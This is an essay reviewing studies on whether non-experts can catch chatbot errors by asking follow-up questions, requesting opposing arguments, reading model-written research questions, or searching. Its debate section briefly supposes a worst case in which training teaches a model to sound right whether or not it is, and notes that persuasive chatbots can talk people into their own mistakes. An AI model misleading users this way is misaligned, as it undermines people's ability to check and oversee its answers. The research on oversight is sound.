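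Changes in people's confidence fit this difference between the two sets. On QuALITY, average confidence rose from 38% without the model to 75% with it, close to the actual score. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured at each level of confidence, fell from 17 points to 7. On MMLU, confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and the gap doubled from 6 points to 12. When the pooled vote of the four MMLU participants reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. So people who had no text to check became more accurate with the model but also overconfident.

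Whichever explanation is right, the MMLU gain depended on the model being weak. If people know 43% of the answers and the model gets 57% right, combining their answers adds about 18 points to the model's score. With a model that gets 95% right, the same people could add about two points, and only if they never overruled it on a hunch. People who ask a chatbot about a subject they know nothing about can't add even that much, so any gain has to come from the questioning. Recchia and colleagues tested people in roughly this position, but they taught all of them to cross-examine the model, so their study has no untrained group either.

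### How much people question a chatbot unprompted

Most people seem to question chatbots much less than these paid participants did. Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test, with ChatGPT-4o to help. On average, participants got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5. Nobody scored above 16, so the average estimate was higher than the best score. Slightly more than half of the participants did better than ChatGPT alone.

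The researchers classed 59% of participants as highly trusting, based on how they described using ChatGPT. These people had typically pasted in the question and accepted the answer. Another 22% said they had used ChatGPT only to check answers they had worked out themselves. Participants were barely more confident when they were right (82 out of 100) than when they were wrong (77), so their confidence would have been a poor guide to which answers to question.

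According to *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, Neuroscience News' reprint of the university's announcement, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. The 2024 draft reports more prompts, 11,944 in total or about 2.4 for each question a participant answered, but most were copies of the question, with or without its options. Only 3,074 prompts, about 0.6 per question, contained anything else, and these ranged from greetings to requests for clarification. Some participants asked how confident the model was, which is close to a self-critique prompt, but the draft doesn't report how many did or whether it helped them.

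Accounts of the study's size also differ. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* mentions about 500 participants, half of whom used AI. The published abstract gives 246 for the first experiment and 452 for a second, which replicated the findings. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that requiring people to send several prompts might help them judge their own performance. Testing this would be close to the missing trial, although extra prompts could just as easily make people more confident in wrong answers, as the MMLU results show.

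In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people conversed with ChatGPT and then gave their own answers. When ChatGPT's first answer was right, participants agreed with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they agreed in 9 of 13. They therefore rejected about a third of the wrong answers and only one right answer, which is more accurate than always accepting ChatGPT's first answer if at least two of the four rejections of wrong answers led to the right one. But ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer during the conversation, and some participants may have known the answer already, so it is unclear how much their questions contributed to these results. In the nine cases where participants agreed with a wrong answer, their average confidence was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they agreed with a right one.

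### What people say they do

People report questioning chatbots more than the law-school study suggests. TELUS Digital (2026) polled 1,000 US adults who use AI assistants, and 60% said they had asked a follow-up question like "Are you sure?" at least a few times. The two findings are compatible because a person can challenge a chatbot a few times and accept everything else it says.

Only 14% said the assistant had changed its response. Of those, 25% felt the new response was more accurate, 8% felt it was less accurate, 40% felt it was the same as the original, and 26% couldn't tell which was correct. If the 14% refers to all 1,000 respondents, about 35 people felt the new response was more accurate.

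TELUS Digital paid for the poll and used it to promote its data and evaluation services. In the announcement's headline, the company claims that accuracy rarely improves when people question an AI. The poll can't show this, because it recorded people's impressions and nobody checked the answers. The 26% who said they couldn't tell were perhaps the most realistic, since a person who couldn't judge the first answer may be no better at judging the second.

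The 14% is also surprisingly low. The company's director of AI growth, Steve Nemzer, says respondents' experiences closely matched its laboratory tests, but in those tests GPT-5.2 changed at least 39% of its answers after "Are you sure?". At that rate, someone who challenged the model three times would have roughly a three-in-four chance of seeing at least one change. Perhaps GPT-5.2 changed its answers much less often in ordinary use, or respondents forgot the changes or missed them in long replies. The survey question's wording may also have led them to think of a single occasion.

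Many people say they check AI answers against other sources, but not consistently. In the same poll, 88% had seen an AI make a mistake, yet 15% said they always fact-check its answers this way, 30% usually do, 37% sometimes do, and 18% rarely or never do.

### Which answers people choose to check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found little sign that people question only the doubtful answers, which would save time and avoid many false alarms. They showed 199 participants six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and deliberately made three of the answers wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or consult another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

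Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some people checked every answer, and others checked none. The same attitudes would probably determine who uses self-critique prompts, so sceptics would get more false alarms and trusting users would never see an objection.

Readers could have spotted clues in some of the wrong answers without doing any research. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. *Anopheles* is a genus of insects, so a reader who thought about the word "single" could have become suspicious.

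People who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not. Asking a second chatbot may therefore help more than asking the first one again. But participants chose their own sources, so those who asked a second chatbot may simply have been better at such questions. The experiment also favoured second opinions, because its chatbot was wrong half the time and almost any independent system would have done better. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time, the second system would often have been the one that was wrong when the two disagreed.

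Yazan and colleagues found that participants given a friendly version of the chatbot agreed with wrong answers more often than those given a neutral one. Someone who asks a friendly chatbot whether it is sure may therefore be reassured by its tone rather than by good reasons, though the study didn't test this directly.

### Long conversations about the news

People will talk to a chatbot at length if a study is set up for it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged it again. The discussions averaged nine exchanges per item, the maximum the system allowed.

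Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. People who started with the wrong judgment changed it in 81% of conversations, and people who started with the right one kept it in 99%. These would be very good results for a self-critique prompt, because people corrected most wrong judgments and rarely gave up a correct one.

But the errors were the participants' own. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people of the correct verdict, and before the study they removed the 6 items out of 55 that it had misjudged. A participant who believed everything it said would have done very well. If they had kept those items, the chatbot would have argued for the wrong verdict on about one item in nine, and the study might have shown whether people noticed. Instead, it shows that a chatbot can talk people out of a mistake, and the same persuasiveness could make the chatbot's own mistakes harder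 to catch.

The study also followed people for four weeks, with a session every two weeks. At the end of each session, participants judged new items without help, and their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Both of these tests came straight after using the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the drop as a decline from before the study started. On items judged at the start of a session, before using the chatbot, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could have been due to chance. All participants used the chatbot, so fatigue or boredom may explain some of the drop.

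The researchers classed a fifth of the participants as having moved from relying on their own judgment to passively accepting the chatbot's guidance. About a quarter of all participants felt they were getting better at spotting fake news, even as the group's unaided scores fell. Practice talking to a chatbot therefore doesn't necessarily make people better at questioning its answers, though these participants had little reason to learn to question them, because the chatbot was almost always right.

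## Does seeing the case for the opposite answer help?

The chatbot in Rani and colleagues' study argued for one verdict on each news item and usually persuaded people. With an opposing-case prompt such as "Convince me otherwise", the user sees an argument for each side. If arguments for true answers tend to be more convincing than arguments for false ones, a person who knows nothing about the subject could usually choose correctly by comparing the two.

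In several experiments, people read arguments for two competing answers and then chose between them. The researchers always provided the arguments, so none shows what happens when users ask for the opposing case themselves. In one experiment, participants could also question a model freely after reading the arguments, which comes fairly close.

### Arguments for both answers, then a conversation

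For the first study in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language in which participants had to pick the grammatical sentence. GPT-3.5 had already answered every question, and the researchers call its answer the model's guess. They gave each person three questions it had got right and one it had got wrong, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

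Participants first estimated the probability of each answer without help. Half of them then read two model-written arguments, one for each answer. Next, everyone questioned GPT-3.5 and gave a final estimate. The instructions for both groups recommended tactics from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, such as asking for facts before asking for an answer. Participants weren't allowed to use other sources, and they typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

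| | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| People before the conversation | 55% |
| People after the conversation, no arguments | 69% |
| People after the conversation, with arguments | 73% |
| The model's guesses | 75% |

Neither group beat the deference baseline of 75%. The group without arguments fell significantly short of it, while the shortfall in the group with arguments could be due to chance. These results don't show that the arguments helped, because they compare each group with the baseline and not with the other group. When Recchia and colleagues ran their planned comparison of how much each group improved over the conversation, they found no reliable difference.

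When the researchers looked only at the questions where the model's guess was wrong, they did find that people who had read both arguments were right more often, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). They hadn't planned this comparison, which makes it weaker evidence. They report no matching loss on the questions where the guess was right.

The published figures suggest there was probably a small loss where the guess was right. The group with arguments got about 15 more answers right in total. Across both groups, people were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the guess was wrong. If all 15 extra answers came from those cases, the 72 would split into about 44 with arguments and 28 without. Under a simple test, a gap that size has about a 2% chance of arising by luck. A p-value below 0.001 needs a wider gap, such as 48 to 24, so the group with arguments must then have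 got several fewer answers right where the guess was right. This depends on the exact test the researchers used, but a few lost answers among 288 would be easy to miss.

The 72 successes were only 37.5% of the cases where the guess was wrong, so people would have done better on those questions by tossing a coin. Where the guess was right, they accepted it about 82% of the time, which left about 100 correct guesses that they failed to accept. Questioning the model therefore lost them more correct answers than it gained.

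### Less trust, but not more selective trust

Over the conversation, participants who hadn't read the arguments increased the odds they gave to the model's guess by a factor of about five on average, compared with about three for those who had read them. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 83% without the arguments and 75% with them.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether the arguments lowered trust in wrong guesses more than in right ones. Participants overall moved less towards wrong guesses than towards right ones, but the arguments didn't significantly widen that gap. The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical of the model whether it was right or wrong.

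General scepticism can still change more answers when the guess is wrong than when it is right. People's odds rose by a factor of about 2.2 for wrong guesses and 4.5 for right ones, so more people were probably near 50% when the guess was wrong. A small loss of trust can make someone at 55% switch answers, while someone at 85% would only become slightly less confident.

That lost confidence also made participants' probability estimates less accurate overall. The group with arguments had a Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the group without. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Doubting right answers raises the score, as does trusting wrong ones, and participants saw three right guesses for every wrong one. The groups didn't differ on the other calibration measures that the researchers had planned to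 explore.

Recchia and colleagues say in their overview of the study that GPT-4 wrote the arguments, but in an appendix they say ChatGPT 3.5 did. The appendix is more likely to be right, because the instructions called the texts the assistant's arguments, and the assistant was GPT-3.5. The researchers may have confused the two models in the overview, since they used GPT-4 in their other study and the 75% accuracy reported for GPT-4 in the overview is attributed to GPT-3.5 in the appendix. If GPT-4 did write the arguments, participants read a stronger model's case for and against a weaker model's answers, which is different from asking a chatbot to argue with itself.

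### How people got past a wrong guess

The researchers read all 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer despite a wrong guess.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer by probing, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer during the conversation | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
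| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant used an outside source | 1 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |

In the 20 conversations where the model supported the right answer, it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked earlier. The answer sometimes changed because models choose words partly at random and participants phrased their questions differently. Participants in these 20 conversations only had to believe the model to reach the right answer.

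The 40 conversations in the first row are better evidence that a non-expert can expose an error by questioning a model. They make up about a fifth of the 192 cases where the guess was wrong. But the researchers didn't count how often contradictions led people to reject a right guess, so we can't tell whether contradictions were a reliable sign of error. They also didn't report how many of the 40 participants had read the opposing arguments, so it's unclear whether the arguments suggested useful questions or just made people more willing to disagree.

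One participant's questions may have helped the model more than they helped the participant. The researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's style of questioning on 72 other questions. Imitating one participant, whose conversations were unusually long, gave the best result, raising the model's score from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think the length gave the model more opportunity to work through the problem, as step-by-step reasoning does. This was the best of 192 attempts, so luck may also have contributed. Current reasoning models do much of their reasoning before they answer, so a user would probably gain less from prolonging the conversation.

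### The case for and against a factual claim

Participants in both groups of Recchia and colleagues' study talked to the model, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reading two arguments. Si, Goyal and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which people used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other players.

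Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, or two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Another group instead read ten Wikipedia passages that ChatGPT had used to write its explanations. In the table, "right" and "wrong" refer to the verdict in ChatGPT's single explanation, even for participants who didn't see it.

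| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| A case for and a case against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Seeing both cases instead of one explanation raised accuracy by 21 percentage points where ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where ChatGPT was right. Both differences were statistically significant, although each group had only 16 people. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly, so the loss applied to many more claims than the gain. Weighting the results by how often ChatGPT was right or wrong gives an accuracy of about 69% for people who saw both cases. People who saw the single explanation scored 74%, and always accepting ChatGPT's verdict would have scored 78%.

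People who read both cases did better than people who saw only the claim, so the cases contained useful information. When Si and colleagues asked participants to explain judgments based on both cases, about 42% of the explanations showed that people had compared how convincing the two sides were. In another 27%, people had noticed that both sides supported the same answer. For example, one claim was that the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane* had sold for over a hundred thousand dollars. Even when arguing for the claim, ChatGPT said there was more than one sled, so readers could tell that the claim was false.

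Other weak arguments were also easy to spot. ChatGPT disputed the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons by arguing that there had been proposals for future missions and that 14 moons contradicted "more than 13". A reader can reject this argument without knowing any astronomy. But this was ChatGPT in mid-2023, and a current model would probably make a better case for a false answer, which would remove one of the clues that helped these participants.

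When both cases were well written, people had little basis for choosing between them. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, with 2,326. ChatGPT's case for the claim repeated the third-place ranking, and its case against ranked him fifth. Fifth is correct, but a person who doesn't follow baseball couldn't tell that from either text.

The participants who read both cases never saw a verdict from ChatGPT. A person who types an opposing-case prompt has already read the model's answer and often found it plausible, so the opposing case probably reduces their deference less than it did in this study. The 21-point gain and the 14-point loss may therefore both be smaller for chatbot users. Recchia and colleagues' participants could see the model's own verdict on request, and the arguments changed their overall accuracy by only a few points.

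### Arguments about a text that people can't read in full

People also ask chatbots about long documents they have no time to read. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, using arguments written by people. Fourteen experienced writers argued for a right or a wrong answer to questions about the long stories in QuALITY, which Bowman and colleagues also used, and supported each argument with short excerpts. They earned a bonus when a reader chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The readers, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, with access to the whole story.

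Workers were more accurate when they saw the excerpts, but adding the arguments didn't help. Accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with the excerpts added, and 68–72% with both excerpts and arguments, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option. About a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them. Workers were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although arguments for right answers weren't significantly longer than those for wrong ones.

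The arguments may have failed to help because neither responded to the other, so false statements went unchallenged. The researchers tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by paying writers to rebut the existing arguments. Sixteen people who had done well in a trial run answered the questions. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain if unsure.

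Readers who saw only the excerpts chose correctly 74.8% of the time and incorrectly 17.5% of the time. With the arguments and rebuttals added, the figures were 72.2% and 20.7%. When the researchers penalized wrong answers more heavily, readers abstained more, and about 13% of answers were wrong with or without the arguments and rebuttals. None of the differences in accuracy was significant.

The researchers didn't tell the writers of the original arguments which answer was right. But those writers had read the stories and earned more when they persuaded a reader to choose a wrong answer, so their arguments may have been more misleading than a chatbot's. Even so, the results suggest asking for something other than an opposing argument when the answer depends on a document. Readers could check the excerpts for each possible answer, and Bowman and colleagues' participants found quotations useful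 for the same reason.

### Debate, and an adviser who is wrong half the time

Much of the optimism about showing people opposing cases comes from research on debate, in which two people or two AI systems argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Researchers study debate as a way for humans to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A chatbot that argues both sides for a user produces something similar to a debate, but usually without rebuttals.

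*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions one adviser who argues for a single answer. The questions were again about long stories, which only the debaters and advisers could read. They could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. When the debaters and advisers were people, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 took those roles, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy, which is not a significant difference.

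These judges weren't typical non-experts, because most of the 19 participants, who took turns judging and debating, were on New York University's debate team, and most of the others were on the research team. Even they sometimes believed the wrong debater because that debater's case matched a mistaken intuition. The researchers attributed 29% of the errors in debates between people to this. The fact that Los Angeles is on the coast could mislead someone in the same way.

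More importantly, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues had good reasons for this. As in a debate, the judge had no more reason to expect one answer than the other, and the setup imitated a worst case in which training has taught a model to sound right whether or not it is. But a judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would score only 50%, the same as guessing. An ordinary chatbot's answer is usually much better evidence than that, and a user who gives both sides equal weight ignores some of that evidence.

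For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical masks. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite verdicts or one copy that argued for a verdict chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two copies and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one.

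Rahman and colleagues also found that participants with a single adviser were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. About half of the participants who started with the right answer abandoned it after a wrong adviser argued against it. One can use the 84% and 37% rates to estimate how participants would have done with a more reliable adviser, assuming they treated it the same way.

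| How often the single adviser is right | People with one adviser | People with two opposing advisers | Always accepting the single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| 75% | 72% | 70% | 75% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% | 90% |

Accuracy with two advisers is the same in every row because a debate always has one right side and one wrong side, however reliable the model is when it chooses its own answer. Once a single adviser is right more than about 70% of the time, people do better with it than with the debate. Assuming that people's behaviour stays the same probably understates the change. If people learned that an adviser was usually right, they would trust it more, which would raise their accuracy when it was right and lower it when it was wrong.

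The choice of adviser also explains why two studies seem to disagree about confidence. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people had better Brier scores with two opposing advisers (0.231) than with one (0.335), while Recchia and colleagues found that opposing arguments made the score worse. People have good reason to doubt an adviser that is wrong half the time, but the same doubt does more harm when the adviser is right three times out of four.

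*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports a related comparison, with a language model as the judge. The judge was right on 73.5% of easy questions with one adviser, 82.2% with a separate adviser for each answer, and 82.5% with a full debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from presenting both sides rather than from rebuttals. That is encouraging for opposing-case prompts, which rarely produce rebuttals, but the comparison has the same weakness because the single adviser was assigned an answer, whereas a chatbot gives its own.

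The single-adviser condition can look even worse when the adviser is more capable. Recchia and colleagues report that in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result. An adviser that has to defend the wrong answer half the time misleads judges more as it becomes more persuasive. But a chatbot that chooses its own answer also gives fewer wrong answers as it becomes more capable, so extra trust may be justified.

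A fairer comparison lets the single adviser argue for its own answer. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Kenton and colleagues (2024), in which weaker language models judged stronger ones. Seeing both sides made the judges more accurate when the stronger model was wrong and less accurate when it was right, with no consistent advantage overall. Si and colleagues' human readers showed the same pattern. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method gave human judges an advantage over seeing only a modern, leading model's own answer and reasons.

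### When weaker deference pays

The most likely explanation for these results is that an opposing case makes people defer less to the model. Suppose that it raises their accuracy by *g* points on questions the model gets wrong and lowers it by *l* points on questions the model gets right. It then improves their overall score only if the model's accuracy is below:

*g* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

This has the same form as Lee's rule for deciding when to accept a model's second answer. In Si and colleagues' experiment, *g* was 21 and *l* was 14, so two opposing explanations would have beaten one only if ChatGPT had been right less than 60% of the time. At the same rates, people using a model that is right 95% of the time would score about 84% with one explanation and 72% with both.

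The loss was evidently much smaller when Recchia and colleagues' participants could also question the model. If the 72 successes did split 48 to 24, *g* was 25 points and *l* about 3, so the opposing arguments would help with any model that is right less than about 89% of the time. This very rough estimate suggests that an opposing case does less harm when the user still has access to the model's own view.

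A user could avoid the loss entirely if the opposing case were reliably weak whenever the original answer was right. GPT-4 came close to this in Michael and colleagues' experiment. When it argued alone for an answer, judges decided correctly 87% of the time if that answer was wrong and 74% of the time if it was right, apparently because GPT-4 defended wrong answers badly. But GPT-4 could see the whole story, including the evidence against the wrong answers it defended. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer because it lacks a fact may also lack that fact when it argues for the right one. Its opposing case would then be correct but weak, and a reader who judged the case by its strength would keep the wrong answer.

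Non-experts may also be poor judges of an argument's strength. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, in conversations with language models, arguments for true and false positions were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own view. Arguments for falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. This protection is limited because people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. False arguments might have been easier to spot if these people had read two arguments side by side. Still, the result would explain why Recchia and colleagues saw trust fall without becoming clearly more selective.

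In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) propose building opposition into AI tools instead of leaving it to users. Language models would act as devil's advocates, challenging explanations of an AI system's decisions. The paper includes sample prompts, such as one that asks for competing interpretations, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested how well they work. It also cites earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues, in which designs that forced people to think harder reduced overreliance but were the least popular with users. An opposing-case prompt lets people choose when to make that effort, although they may not use it on the answers that most need it.

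An opposing case may be more useful for finding something to check than for deciding which answer is right. ChatGPT ranked Joe Torre third in one argument and fifth in the other, and anyone can look up his rank without knowing which argument is better. Si and colleagues didn't test opposing arguments together with the Wikipedia passages, but they did give one group the passages with a single ChatGPT explanation. When the explanation was wrong, that group scored 43%, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. The difference could be due to chance in groups this small, but it suggests that people can follow the model's mistake even when they have the evidence.

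## Does a list of the answer's weak points help people check it?

A weak-point prompt, such as "What are you unsure about in your answer?", gives the user a list of things to check instead of a rival case to weigh. Some items are assumptions about the user's own situation, which the user can confirm or correct from memory. Others are factual doubts, which a non-expert can settle only by looking them up, understanding what they find, and working out whether it changes the answer.

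### Assumptions about the user

In TechRadar's itinerary and laptop examples, ChatGPT listed mostly assumptions about the user, which Schwartz could judge without research. Irrelevant assumptions of this kind are also quick to dismiss. For example, a parent whose child has stopped napping can immediately dismiss a worry about nap times. Schwartz suggests asking "what could I tell you that would make you more sure?", which steers the model towards listing such assumptions.

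Even these lists included some doubts about facts. ChatGPT had estimated travel times, for example, and a family that knows where its hotel is may not know how long the drives take. The laptop's owner can describe the symptoms but may have to ask a repair shop whether a new battery would fix them and what it would cost. Personal details make an answer fit the user better, but they don't show whether its factual claims are true.

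### Research questions written by the model

The closest test of whether people can act on factual doubts is a second study that Recchia and colleagues ran alongside their experiment on opposing arguments. They paid 106 UK freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Few participants had professional experience in law or medicine.

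For each question, participants estimated the probability of each option, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. About half of them, chosen at random, also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Everyone then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

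To get the research questions, the researchers showed GPT-4 its own answer, described it as an AI assistant's, and asked what a person should look up to check it. They also told it to give each question a priority, based partly on its own uncertainty. This is much like pasting an answer into a new chat with a weak-point prompt, except that the researchers wrote the prompt and participants couldn't reply to the model.

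| Share of questions right | With research questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 73% | 74% |
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% |

The research questions didn't improve accuracy, and the small overall difference could be due to chance. Because the study was large, an average benefit of more than about one percentage point on these 48 questions is unlikely, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads.

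In the first wave, people given the research questions did significantly worse, by about one question in 48. There was no such difference in the second wave. By then the researchers had begun paying $15 for each correct answer and had told people they could research for longer than 20 minutes. They treat the comparison between waves as exploratory, and the second wave was small, so it is unclear whether the questions made people do worse in the first wave and, if so, whether these changes removed the effect.

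GPT-4 got 36 of the 48 questions right, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 75% without doing any research. Participants each spent about 16 hours on research and, on average, scored no higher than that.

### A Lojban example

In one question, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, with the explanation that *krixa* means "scream". The table paraphrases GPT-4's six research questions, and the last column shows whether the answer to each could help someone choose between the options.

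| Research question | GPT-4's priority | Could it help someone choose? |
|---|---|---|
| What does *klaku* mean? | High | Yes |
| What does *krixa* mean? | High | Yes |
| Do the opening words mean "At the funeral, I"? | Medium | No, both options contain them |
| Does the phrase around the verb mean "can only"? | Medium | No, both options contain it |
| Is there a better translation than either option? | Low | No |
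| Could an idiom or nuance affect the translation? | Low | Perhaps |

The researchers told GPT-4 to include only questions that would help people choose between the options, but at least three of these would not. Someone who divided their 20 minutes equally among the questions would have spent half of it on those three. Most people could also think of the two useful questions themselves by comparing the options.

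### Why the research questions may not have helped

Recchia and colleagues suggest that the list added to people's mental load, because they had to divide their attention between their own line of inquiry and the model's. Consistent with this, they also found that people with the research questions gained less confidence in the correct option between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their research than people without the questions did. The questions may therefore have made the research less productive.

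Many of the research questions were also weak. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 28 of the 72 research questions (39%) likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. They judged 10 of 18 helpful for surgery and 4 of 18 for Lojban. Every list of six contained at least one helpful question, so GPT-4 could point towards its own mistakes, but readers had to work out which questions were the helpful ones.

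GPT-4's priorities would have helped a little with this. The experts, who couldn't see the priorities, approved of 22 of the 43 questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority and only 6 of the other 29. However, GPT-4 marked about 60% of its questions as high priority, and someone who researched only those would still have found about half of them unhelpful.

The experts' ratings cover only wrong answers, but a useful list should also be different when the answer is right. The lists couldn't differ in length, because the prompt required exactly six questions. An exploratory analysis suggests that the lists made people doubt GPT-4 mainly when it was right. People with the research questions moved towards its right answers less than people without them, but moved towards its wrong answers just as much. In the other study, the opposing arguments did seem to help people when the model was wrong.

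Recchia and colleagues also suggest that the subjects were too hard for people to learn in the time they had, even with guidance. The researchers had also reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the original text. But difficulty can't explain everything, because a few people did very well using only search.

Ten people did the same task without seeing GPT-4's answers or its research questions. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. One got 43 questions right and another got 42, both more than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others got only 24 and 28.

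This group was very small, and the researchers recruited it separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Its scores also varied so much that the true average for such people could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-60s to the low 80s. The comparison therefore can't show whether GPT-4's answers helped. But people who saw those answers had much more similar scores, as we would expect if most of them ended up agreeing with GPT-4 on most questions. This suggests that seeing an answer first may help people who are bad at research but hold back those who are good at it.

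One screen recording, apparently from one of the two top scorers, shows how much work a single question could take. For the funeral sentence, the person first searched for "lojban klaku krixa", using the words from the model's two useful questions. The results included a dictionary entry that defined *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling, much as GPT-4 had said. Yet the person went on browsing and reading for more than 200 further steps. The English word "cry" can mean either weep or shout, so a beginner could easily read the entry and still be unsure.

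### Research that supports a wrong answer

On average, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened in the second wave too, when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Their research had some value, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. They suspect that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, including claims irrelevant to the choice.

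The Lojban list shows how this could happen. If GPT-4 had chosen the wrong option, someone who looked up the opening words would still have found that they mean "At the funeral, I", as GPT-4 had said. They would have found the same thing if GPT-4 had been right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the finding should not have changed their confidence. They may still feel that the answer has passed a test, and a long list of weak points gives a wrong answer many chances to pass tests like this one.

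Bias may be only part of the explanation. GPT-4 may have got some of these questions wrong because widely available sources support the wrong option, and those sources could mislead an open-minded reader too. Researchers could test this by asking people to look into the same questions without first seeing an answer, but they would need many more than ten participants.

### When a search settles the matter

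Searching helped people more in an experiment with easier questions. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 people nine chatbot answers each. Three were accurate, three contained a small error and three were badly wrong. One question was what happens if you swallow gum. The accurate answer was that it generally passes through the body. The slightly wrong answer added that it often blocks the intestines, and the badly wrong answer was that it wraps itself around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

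The researchers randomly assigned people to see only the answers, to see Google's top three results as well, or to run a Google search themselves. Everyone rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| Average rating | Accurate answers | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| With Google's top three results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
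| With their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Searching more than doubled the gap between people's ratings of accurate and slightly wrong answers, from 0.32 to 0.74 points. It also raised the ratings of accurate answers, so it did more than make people suspicious. But people who searched still rated the slightly wrong answers above the middle of the scale.

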